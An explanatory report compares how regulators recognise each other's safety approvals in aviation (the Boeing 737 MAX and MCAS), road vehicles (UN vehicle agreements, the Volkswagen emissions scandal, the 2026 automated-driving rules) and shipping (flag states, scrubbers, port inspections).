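The basic text for US and European regulators is the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* on aviation safety, in force since 2011. Under Article 4, each side accepts the other's approvals and findings of compliance without having to adopt the other's standards. The FAA can check a Boeing design against European rules on behalf of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and EASA can check an Airbus design against US rules for the FAA.

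The details are in the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, now in their seventh revision. They provide three routes:

- **Acceptance.** The home regulator's approval counts automatically. Minor design changes take this route.
- **Streamlined validation.** The importing authority issues its own certificate without any technical review, within 15 working days for a design change or 20 for a type certificate.
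- **Technical validation.** The importing authority may examine parts of the design itself.

A new airliner goes through technical validation, as does a major change to an existing one if it involves new technology, a novel use of existing technology, an exemption, or a subject on the importing authority's published list of "safety emphasis items". The importing authority reviews only what falls under these triggers and relies on the home regulator for everything else. To read a test report, it must justify the request and get its own management's approval. If it doubts the home regulator's classification of a project, it may mark the project for a later audit but must proceed on that classification in the meantime.

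EASA reviewed the MAX under the fifth revision, from 2015. According to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency concentrated on the main novelties highlighted to it, new compliance questions, and differences between American and European rules. EASA could miss a novel feature that neither Boeing nor the FAA pointed out.

### How much the FAA had left to Boeing

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private parties, and a large unit within Boeing made findings on the FAA's behalf. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, gives the fullest account of how this worked. The FAA set up the review after the crashes, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU.

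Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each of the five aircraft families it had to cover. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX project's certification plans and handed over more as the work went on. It kept the safety documents for the software involved in the crashes at first, but later delegated those too.

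Article 4 of the transatlantic agreement also requires each side to give findings by the other regulator's delegates the same validity as the regulator's own. The FAA's delegates included Boeing employees, so EASA was relying partly on them when it relied on the FAA.

Delegation is common around the world, and the reviewers did not object to it in principle, but arrangements differ. The House of Commons of Canada's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* reports that Canada's transport minister said Boeing had chosen its own delegates, whereas in Canada the regulator selects them from a company's staff.

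### What MCAS did and who knew about it

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

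Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low-speed flight to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Boeing did not update some certification documents to describe the extension. The safety case for MCAS also depended on two assumptions that the Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned.

One assumption was that pilots would react correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time. Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome this. The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and several showing that pilots took longer.

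The other assumption concerned probability. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than 10⁻⁷. Boeing counted a 10⁻³ chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range when the failure happened:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

By this reasoning, the system itself could have a failure probability as high as 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the overall target. The reviewers said this was not a standard industry approach.

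The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but separate groups each received only part of the information about it. In early 2016 Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. The FAA board that set pilot training requirements was not fully aware of the system. EASA later observed that many pilots did not know it was there.

Foreign authorities knew even less about MCAS. EASA reported that nobody had adequately highlighted the system to it as novel or critical. It had instead looked closely at the new engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled spoilers, and at subjects such as wiring rules and unreliable airspeed readings.

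The certification director at Transport Canada, Canada's regulator, told MPs that the department had asked about MCAS during its 2016 review (testimony on openparliament.ca). An MP recalled the director saying earlier that the department was satisfied with the explanation and investigated no further.

Transport Canada also complained in June 2016 that Boeing was departing from standard method without explanation. In May and June 2017 it sent the FAA papers on how Boeing interpreted the rules for identifying a stall and on an anomaly in the automatic flight controls. It said in both papers that they would stay open after Canada approved the aircraft, so that Canadian airlines would not face late deliveries. Canada approved the aircraft on 23 June 2017. The reviewers later thought that MCAS and related functions might count as a stall identification system, in which case their vulnerability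 to a single failure would not have met accepted guidance. Canada's open question about stall identification was therefore close to the flaw, although nobody can know whether pressing it would have exposed the danger.

### Two crashes, four months apart

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA warned that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands, and ordered a flight manual revision telling crews how to respond. EASA adopted the order the same day, but no major authority grounded the aircraft.

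That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 19 November, three weeks after the crash, the FAA and Transport Canada had agreed on a plan to do fewer technical reviews of each other's work, with the eventual goal of routinely accepting each other's certifications.

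On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the next day. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on 13 March, and the FAA grounded it later that day, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

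Foreign authorities had publicly broken with the home regulator within about two days, before investigators had established a cause. The transatlantic agreement allowed this under Article 15, which preserves each side's right to take immediate safety measures, provided that it informs the other within 15 days. Article 18 provides a slower remedy for disputes over findings. If consultations fail, one side can suspend acceptance of the disputed findings on 30 days' notice, but earlier certificates remain valid. This remedy would have been of little use in March 2019, when the aircraft were already in service.

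The bans on foreign-registered aircraft were harder to reconcile with Article 33, which an American court had relied on to reject a similar US ban on DC-10s. Whether they were legal became a much less pressing question once the FAA grounded the MAX itself.

### What the joint review found

The reviewers reported in October 2019 and made 12 main recommendations. They concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's plan for certifying it was adequate. They believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They also found signs that Boeing employees acting for the FAA were under undue pressure, and that company procedures made it harder for them to speak directly to FAA engineers.

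The reviewers described certification documents so fragmented that even a specialist would have struggled to see how MCAS worked as a whole. Important safety analyses reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's engineers had understood the system, the agency would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

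The third problem was the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer certify a modified aircraft by reassessing only the changed parts and whatever those changes affect. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as its predecessor, and the rule did not require reassessing them because it covered only parts that MCAS affected, not parts that affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended extending the rule to "areas affecting a change" and examining how every change fits the whole aircraft, including its crew.

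They also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new type certificate and which standards applied to it. Another authority that checked only for compliance with those rules would have found nothing wrong.

One finding was that Boeing assumed pilots would act immediately and did not allow for different training abroad. The United States generally requires airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience, but some countries let co-pilots fly with only a commercial licence. An approval that is sound for American crews may therefore not be sound for crews trained elsewhere.

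### What other authorities wanted before the MAX returned

EASA set four conditions. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself rather than delegate to the FAA, and it would review other safety-critical systems, including areas that the transatlantic arrangements left to the Americans. It also wanted a complete understanding of both accidents and adequate pilot training. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, called the wider review "not very popular with our American colleagues", according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019).

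EASA found more problems in its wider review. A fault in one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser without a command, and Boeing had to separate the wiring. EASA's pilots got simulator results that differed from those in Boeing's documents. The procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much work, so Boeing rewrote it. EASA also barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches because Boeing had not adequately tested how sensor failures would affect them. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods "were not an isolated case".

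Transport Canada's conditions covered pilot workload, the design of the flight controls and minimum training, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. Its officials pushed hard for simulator training, which Boeing accepted in early 2020. China wanted approved design changes, retrained pilots and clear findings about the accidents.

| Authority | Halted flights | Cleared the aircraft | Time between |
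|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| EU | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22 months |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Nearly 33 months |

Brazil cleared the MAX a week after the United States did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Trade tension between the United States and China makes it hard to judge how much of that delay was due to safety concerns.

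### Validation up to 2026

After the crashes, Ky said that EASA would assess American aircraft itself and get more involved in safety-critical systems, Travel Weekly reported. He warned that this would delay certification. The training firm Sassofia (2026) says EASA is much more involved in new Boeing projects such as the 777X than it was before the MAX, especially in flight controls, avionics and human factors.

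The United States also tightened its rules on delegation. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say in which company employees act on its behalf.

The written procedures have changed less than Ky's remarks might suggest. The current version, in force since June 2025, still aims to reduce the importing authority's involvement, and the FAA and EASA measure the reduction by counting the hours each spends on validation. Their lists of safety emphasis items are meant to shrink as the two sides harmonise their rules, but EASA has added subjects to its list for large aeroplanes, including system safety requirements. It can therefore examine more of a Boeing design under these procedures.

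### Did recognition fail?

Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife and three children in the Ethiopian crash, told the Canadian House of Commons committee that Transport Canada had acted "like a mere rubber-stamping authority". The open papers from 2017 support this criticism, since the department approved the aircraft while its own questions were still unanswered.

But more checking might not have caught the fault. Canada asked about MCAS and took almost three months longer than the EU to approve the MAX, but still missed the danger. EASA flagged wiring rules and unreliable airspeed in its first review, and later found serious problems with both. The chief engineer of a Canadian engine maker told the committee that an importing authority would be looking for "a needle in a haystack" if neither the manufacturer nor the home regulator had identified a risk.

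The argument for the system is that authorities kept the power to ground the aircraft even after recognizing another regulator's approval. Within three days of the second crash, almost every MAX in the world was grounded. Foreign authorities then used their power over its return to service to obtain changes and training that made the aircraft safer. However, few countries have both a market large enough to exert this leverage and the engineers to conduct an independent review.

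Authorities had those powers after the first crash too, but did not use them for more than four months. During that time, authorities outside the US relied heavily on the FAA, partly because ICAO's rules restrict what participants in an accident investigation may disclose. They could still have asked the FAA for more information. Transport Canada requested the FAA's full analysis only after the Ethiopian crash, and the FAA then provided it, an official told MPs in testimony on openparliament.ca.

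## Road vehicles: mutual recognition of type approvals

If one country's vehicle authority approves a headlamp under a UN Regulation, every other country that applies the same Regulation must allow its sale. Vehicle authorities in dozens of countries have given up most of the freedom EASA had to choose which parts of a Boeing design to re-examine.

To get a type approval, a manufacturer submits a type of vehicle or part to a national authority, which checks it against the rule and declares that it conforms. The authority may appoint a laboratory, called a technical service, to run the tests. The manufacturer then certifies that every copy it sells is identical to the approved type. The United States and Canada instead use self-certification for vehicle safety. The manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rule, and the government can check samples already on sale.

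### Choosing rules one at a time

The UN's 1958 Agreement had 62 parties by June 2026, including the EU, Britain, Japan and Russia. Its third revision (United Nations, 2016) took effect in September 2017. The Agreement has about 180 UN Regulations attached to it, on subjects such as brakes, tyres and child seats.

A country can join the agreement without applying any of its Regulations. Viet Nam did so in 2023, and Andorra accepted only eight that year, according to the declarations listed by the United Nations. Japan accepted five when it joined in 1998 and has since added many more. Article 11 prohibits reservations, except to the clauses on arbitration, so a country that accepts a Regulation must accept all of it.

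A country that applies a UN Regulation must accept approvals granted under the Regulation's latest version "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". It may keep its own national rule, even a stricter one, but only as an alternative that manufacturers can choose. For example, if a country's own rule requires stronger seat anchorages than the UN Regulation does, a foreign manufacturer can ignore that rule and sell seats there with a UN approval from elsewhere. To keep those seats out, the country would have to stop applying the Regulation, which requires a year's notice.

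Countries can more easily refuse laxer approvals. A country may go on issuing approvals under an older version of a Regulation, but once any transition period ends, other countries need not accept them. A similar rule applies to approvals of whole vehicles, which can have several levels of stringency. Countries must accept those at the highest level but may refuse the rest.

### Votes, objections and the EU's weight

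A new Regulation needs a four-fifths majority of the parties voting, and at least half of all parties must take part. The UN then notifies every party, and the Regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An adopted Regulation does not bind a party that objected or gave notice that it will not apply the Regulation yet.

The same fractions govern amendments, but they are counted only among the parties that apply the Regulation, and an adopted amendment binds all of those parties. A country that is outvoted must either accept the amendment or stop applying the whole Regulation.

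Before the third revision, adopting a new Regulation required a two-thirds majority rather than four-fifths. The EU can cast its members' votes as a block, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, Australia, Malaysia, Russia and Japan proposed the higher threshold in 2014 because the EU could reach two-thirds alone. With its present 27 members, the EU could outvote 13 other countries under the old rule (27/40 = 67.5%) but only six under the new one (27/33 = 81.8%). It can still block any new Regulation by itself because it holds well over a fifth of the votes.

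### Faulty products and new technology

Under Article 4 of the Agreement, a country that finds a fault in an approved product must tell the authority that approved it, and that authority must get the fault corrected. If the product fails a technical requirement, the authority must also inform all the other parties, and any of them may ban the product's sale and use until the manufacturer fixes it. The authority must withdraw the approval if the fault remains after three months, a period that can be extended to as many as six months if no party applying the Regulation objects.

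This procedure covers only products that differ from the approved type or do not comply with the Regulation. If a product meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous, the importing country has to seek an amendment or give a year's notice that it will stop applying the Regulation. The transatlantic aviation agreement, by contrast, lets either side take immediate safety measures.

New technology can have the opposite problem, because a safe product may break a rule that nobody wrote with it in mind. Suppose a Regulation requires mirrors and a manufacturer wants to use cameras. Schedule 7, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015) reproduces, provides for an exemption in four steps:

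1. A national authority may grant a provisional approval for its own territory. Other countries may accept it but need not.
2. The authority sends the other parties test results showing that the product is at least as safe as the Regulation requires.
3. The parties applying the Regulation vote, again by four-fifths. If the exemption passes, and no more than a fifth of them object within a month, all must accept it except those that gave notice of disagreement or delay.
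4. The authority proposes an amendment to the Regulation by the next meeting of the relevant working group. If it does not, it must withdraw the exemption.

This is a claim of equivalence that other countries can judge. The last step also pushes the authority to bring the exemption into the common rule, whereas an ordinary national exemption could stay in place for years.

### The 1998 Agreement

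The United States and China never joined the 1958 Agreement. They belong to a parallel treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), which has 40 parties. Several parties, including the EU and Japan, belong to both treaties.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a rule | Four-fifths of those voting, then objections from no more than a fifth of parties | Consensus |
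| Duty of a country that votes for a rule | Apply it from the start date, unless the country gives notice that it will not | Put it through the national rule-making process and seek a prompt decision |
| Stricter national rules | Allowed, but they cannot keep out approved products | Allowed |
| Approvals from other countries | Must accept them under any Regulation the country applies | No duty to accept them |

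A government can vote for a global rule under the 1998 Agreement and still decide, after its own domestic process, not to adopt it. This makes membership easy for a country with a different approval system. But manufacturers gain much less from the common rule, because they may still have to prove compliance separately in each market.

### How Volkswagen's diesels passed

The EU has its own system of type approval for whole cars, and the Volkswagen scandal tested it severely. Before the EU reformed the system, a manufacturer could take a new model to the authority of any member state, and it paid the technical service that tested the car. One approval allowed the model to be sold in all 28 member states, and only the authority that had granted the approval could withdraw it. Another country could refuse to register a dangerous or seriously polluting car, but for no more than six months. The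 Volkswagen group held approvals from Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom.

Diesel cars had to stay below a limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, during a laboratory test that lasted about 20 minutes and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test and turned the exhaust controls up during it, then down on the road. EU law already banned such "defeat devices".

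The evidence came from the United States, where the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road. The group expected the cars to be clean because American limits were stricter than European ones, and it hoped to use the result to press for cleaner cars in Europe. In 2013 the university's researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

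California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, which did not solve the problem. The agencies then said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the defeat device. The first American notice covered about 482,000 cars emitting up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen soon put the worldwide total at about 11 million, roughly 8.5 million of them in Europe.

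Diesel cars from many manufacturers besides Volkswagen also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2016 the British government published tests of 37 diesel models. Cars built to the older European limit of 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre averaged 1,135 on the road, and those built to the newer limit of 80 averaged 500, both more than six times the limit. The government found no other manufacturer using software like Volkswagen's. Manufacturers could exploit a predictable test, and EU law let them reduce exhaust controls to protect the engine, an exception that many approval authorities interpreted generously.

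### How much of this was recognition's fault?

Volkswagen also deceived the American agencies, which had approved its diesels since the 2009 model year without noticing the software. Outside researchers were the first to raise concerns. A second regulator therefore did not prevent the fraud. But once the American agencies had doubts, they could withhold approval of the next year's cars regardless of what any European authority thought. No EU country that only imported the cars had comparable power.

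European authorities also had a warning in 2011, when the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted several times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. But a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no member state had found Volkswagen's device. Under mutual recognition, each country could assume that another had done the checking, and a country with a large car industry had reasons not to examine its own manufacturers too closely.

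The scandal is weaker evidence that manufacturers shop around for lenient regulators. Volkswagen could have applied to another authority, but it sought approval for cars sold under its own brand mainly from its home regulator, the German authority.

An importing country could not withdraw another country's approval, as a dispute over Fiat shows. In 2016 the German authority found that some Fiat diesels cut back their exhaust controls after about 22 minutes, just longer than the laboratory test. Italy, which had approved the cars, replied that the software lawfully protected the engine. Germany complained to the Commission, and the approval remained valid while the Commission tried to mediate and then, in May 2017, opened legal proceedings against Italy.

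### What the EU changed

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, keeps the single approval and lets manufacturers go on choosing the authority. Its main changes concern what happens afterwards:

- Each member state must check vehicles already on the market, with at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before and never fewer than five. A country with two million registrations must therefore make 50 checks.
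- A member state can restrict a non-compliant car on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it.
- The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also assesses the national approval authorities.

A separate reform addressed the predictability of the laboratory test. From September 2017, new diesel models also had to pass a road test, in which they could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. The road test probably did more than the changes to approval to close the gap between laboratory and road emissions, since an honest authority using the old test would still have approved very dirty cars.

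The reform gave the EU a central body that can overrule a national approval. The 1958 Agreement has no such body. However, the European Commission notes that Regulation 2018/858 brings UN Regulations into EU type approval, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, countries voted on rules for automated driving systems, which rely heavily on AI to interpret the car's surroundings and do all the steering, braking and signalling while active. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical requirements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in one and approved the rules unanimously. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, backed the rules under the 1998 Agreement.

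Only the rules under the 1998 Agreement were final when press reports described both sets as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified parties to the 1958 Agreement of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, which started the six-month period for objections. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an estimate of about a month for this process, which does not fit the treaty's timetable.

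No country applied the UN Regulation in early December 2026. Under the 1998 Agreement, each country still has to write its own law. Canada must develop domestic rules over the next few years (Vorano, *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United States said in January that it would put the draft out for public comment. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). The Chinese standards will cover cars that can hand control back to a driver and cars that need no driver under set conditions.

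### What a manufacturer has to show

Under the rules, an automated driving system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. A manufacturer has to support that claim with several kinds of evidence:

- an audited safety management system covering the product from design to retirement
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with proof that the simulations are credible
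- a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell
- monitoring and reporting of how the system performs once it is in use, with a recorder in each vehicle that stores safety data

The rules rely on this evidence more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the UN meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes the rules harder to cheat in the way Volkswagen did, because there is no single short test for the software to detect, and the monitoring data should show when a system drives worse in traffic than on the track.

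Mutual recognition is harder to justify when approval depends on judging a safety case. Two competent laboratories that measure the same headlamp should get nearly the same figure, but equally competent authorities can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Under the 1958 Agreement, the first authority to approve a vehicle decides for every country that applies the Regulation, and a manufacturer that expects one authority to be sceptical can apply to another.

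The Agreement has some protection against this. An authority facing a significant question of interpretation must consult the others and give them 14 days to reply. It then makes the decision itself, unless the replies leave the question unresolved. Once an authority has granted an approval, any country that applies the Regulation can ask for all the information behind it. Officials are also drafting guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to expect (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

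An importing country may still have no one who can use that information. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements applied to authorities receiving approvals as well as those granting them. The United Kingdom answered that they applied only to granting authorities. Small countries therefore do not have to hire specialists they may be unable to find, but they depend on the judgement of whichever authority the manufacturer picked.

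The broad wording might let an importing country act against a recognised car that keeps making dangerous mistakes on its roads. The country can argue that the car poses an unreasonable risk and so breaks the Regulation, which would let the country use Article 4. The approving authority could dispute that, and nobody has yet tested the argument. A country can also allow a car to be sold without allowing it to drive itself, because national traffic law still governs the use of public roads.

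China and the United States, the two countries with the most experience of driverless taxis, are outside the recognition system. Together they had about 8,000 of these taxis in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. Approval by either government will not oblige any other country to accept a vehicle. But a Chinese or American manufacturer can seek approval from an authority in a country that applies the UN Regulation. If the authority grants it, every other country that applies the Regulation will have to accept the approval.

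## Shipping: flag-state exemptions and port inspections

Just as a carmaker can choose which authority approves its vehicles, a shipowner can choose which government regulates the ship for as long as it sails. That government, called the flag state, registers the ship under its flag, applies the international safety rules, arranges surveys and issues certificates that other countries must normally accept. Ships need a regulator whose authority applies wherever they sail because they spend much of their time on the high seas, which belong to no country.

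### Why an owner can pick a lax regulator

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term, so many registries accept foreign owners who have little more than a local agent in the country. Critics call these open registries flags of convenience. Owners use them to cut taxes, hire cheaper crews and register quickly, and some also want lax oversight of the ship's condition.

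Registries earn fees from the ships they register, and an owner who finds a registry too strict can move to another. A small country may also be unable to supervise a fleet that rarely visits its ports. The main safety treaty, the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (SOLAS, 1974), allows the flag state to entrust surveys to private organisations, which the shipowner usually pays. The flag state must still "fully guarantee" the quality of their work, but a government that chose a careless surveyor to save money is unlikely to check the results closely.

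### Tacit acceptance in practice

The first version of SOLAS dates from 1914 and was a response to the Titanic disaster, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of the amendments from 1966 to 1973 met that requirement.

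The 1974 version reversed the default for most technical rules:

1. IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee, in which every party to SOLAS may take part, adopts the amendment by two-thirds of those voting. At least a third of the parties must be present.
3. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or another period of at least one year, unless more than a third of the parties object. Objections from parties that register half the world's merchant tonnage also block it.
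4. Six months later it takes effect for every party that has not objected.

Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the largest open registries, together register roughly 40% of the world's tonnage, so the tonnage rule gives them more influence than their size as countries would suggest.

A state is better off complying with an amendment late than objecting to it. If it objects, other parties no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. If it only needs more time, it can exempt itself for up to a year after the amendment takes effect, and other parties must still honour its certificates.

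The tacit acceptance procedure has gaps. Changes to the articles of SOLAS, or to its chapter on certificates and port inspections, still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Amendments on a ship's structure normally apply only to new ships, so an old ship can trade for decades under older rules. Tacit acceptance also applies only after governments have adopted a proposal. In October 2025 IMO members failed to adopt a framework for cutting ships' greenhouse gas emissions and adjourned for 12 months, according to Clyde & Co's *MARPOL Annex VI (Prevention of Air Pollution from Ships)*.

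### Exemptions and equivalents

A flag state may exempt particular ships from rules that bind it. It may exempt a ship that has to make a single international voyage in exceptional circumstances, or one that stays within 20 miles of land on a sheltered route. It may also exempt a ship with novel features if the rules would seriously impede research into them, but the ship's safety arrangements must be acceptable to the governments of the countries it visits. The radio chapter, as reproduced by Finland's transport agency, Traficom, allows partial exemptions, although the parties call it "highly desirable not to deviate".

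A ship with an exemption must carry a certificate, so an inspector who boards can see what the flag state has waived, but other governments may never learn of it. IMO's *Issue of exemption certificates under the 1974 SOLAS Convention and amendments thereto* lists only a few kinds of exemption that a flag state has to report, including those for novel features. Some registries report more. The Antigua and Barbuda Ship Registry, for example, says it notifies IMO of all its exemptions each year. But without a general duty to report, nobody can compare how freely flag states grant exemptions.

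Regulation 5 of SOLAS Chapter I lets a flag state accept equivalents, meaning different equipment or arrangements, if it is satisfied, "by trial thereof or otherwise", that they are at least as effective as those required. It must send the details and any trial report to IMO, which circulates them. Unlike under the 1958 vehicle agreement, other governments get no vote. The Antigua and Barbuda registry says it can accept an equivalent even where a convention gives no power to exempt.

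### Sulphur scrubbers

IMO's pollution convention, MARPOL, has a similar rule, and shipowners have used it on a large scale. Since January 2020, MARPOL has limited the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5%, down from 3.5%. The limit is 0.1% in designated emission control areas. Burning sulphur produces gases that damage lungs and cause acid rain. Low-sulphur fuel costs more than the heavy oil that many ships previously burned.

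West P&I's *Regulation 4 Equivalents* reproduces Regulation 4 of MARPOL's air pollution annex, which lets a flag state accept another method if it is "at least as effective in terms of emissions reductions". Many owners therefore kept burning heavy oil and installed scrubbers, which spray the exhaust with water to remove the sulphur. If a ship burns 100 tonnes of oil containing 3% sulphur, its scrubber has to keep at least 2.5 of the 3 tonnes of sulphur out of the air, because the same amount of compliant fuel would contain at most half a tonne.

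An open-loop scrubber pumps its used seawater overboard. A closed-loop scrubber reuses its water and retains more of the residue for disposal ashore, but still discharges some. ENGINE's *European countries to ban open loop scrubber discharge by 2027* reports that about 6,000 ships had scrubbers in 2024 and that about 80% of installations are open-loop, which would be roughly 4,800 ships.

The wash water contains metals and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of persistent toxic compounds. OSPAR, the commission through which 15 European countries and the EU protect the north-east Atlantic, describes the wash water in *Pollution from shipping activities* as highly toxic to organisms near the bottom of the food web, even in small concentrations. A scrubber can still qualify as an equivalent because the test compares only emissions into the air. Regulation 4 also requires flag states to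 "endeavour" not to damage the environment, but this duty is weak, and the flag state may be thousands of miles from the discharge.

Coastal states responded with bans. Since 1 July 2025, Sweden has banned open-loop discharge in its territorial waters, which reach 12 nautical miles from the coast, according to the Swedish Transport Agency's *New rules in Swedish territorial waters*. Denmark and Finland introduced similar rules the same day. Denmark expected its ban to cut discharges of nickel into the sea by up to 20% and of anthracene, a toxic hydrocarbon, by 7%, according to Maritime Professional's *Denmark Bans Discharge of Scrubber Water*.

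In June 2025 the OSPAR countries agreed on a wider ban. OSPAR Decision 2025/01 bans open-loop scrubber discharge in ports and internal waters from July 2027, and all scrubber discharge there from July 2029. Any country may postpone for up to three years if it notifies OSPAR and gives its reasons. Offshore Energy reported that most of the countries also wanted to cover territorial seas, but they lacked consensus and settled for a recommendation. By then more than 40 countries worldwide had some local restriction.

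IMO has been slower. In February 2026 one of its subcommittees discussed letting coastal states restrict discharges in specially protected sea areas but reached no consensus. The *PPR 13 meeting summary* by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, reports that some delegations wanted common rules because national restrictions were multiplying, while others doubted that there was enough peer-reviewed evidence. In Clean Shipping International's *EGCS at PPR 13* (2026), the chairman of the scrubber industry's association objected that the proposal would let coastal states ban discharges without IMO's prior approval or a scientific evaluation.

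Shipowners have a fair complaint, since they bought scrubbers that the common rule allowed and now need to know each coast's rules. The coastal states have a stronger one, because they had no say when a distant flag state approved the scrubbers. Their bans don't fully solve the problem, because a ship can switch its scrubber back on once it leaves their waters.

### Inspections in port

A trading ship has to enter ports, where the local government has authority over it. Under SOLAS, port officials must accept a valid certificate unless there are "clear grounds" for believing the ship doesn't match it. If there are, the officials must keep the ship from sailing until it can do so safely. This system is called port state control. The owner can claim compensation for an undue delay, which discourages officials from detaining ships on a hunch.

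Ports in one region compete for traffic, so a strict port might lose business to a lenient neighbour. European authorities addressed this by agreeing to inspect ships in a common way under the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Paris MoU). It now has 27 active members, covering most of coastal Europe plus Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. Other regions have their own agreements. The Tokyo MoU, which covers the Asia-Pacific, recorded 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to IAPH's *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

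The Paris authorities give each ship a risk profile, which depends partly on the record of its flag. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years. An owner who picks a flag with a bad record can therefore expect more inspections. The authorities can also refuse entry to a ship they have detained repeatedly if its flag has a poor or middling record. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve.

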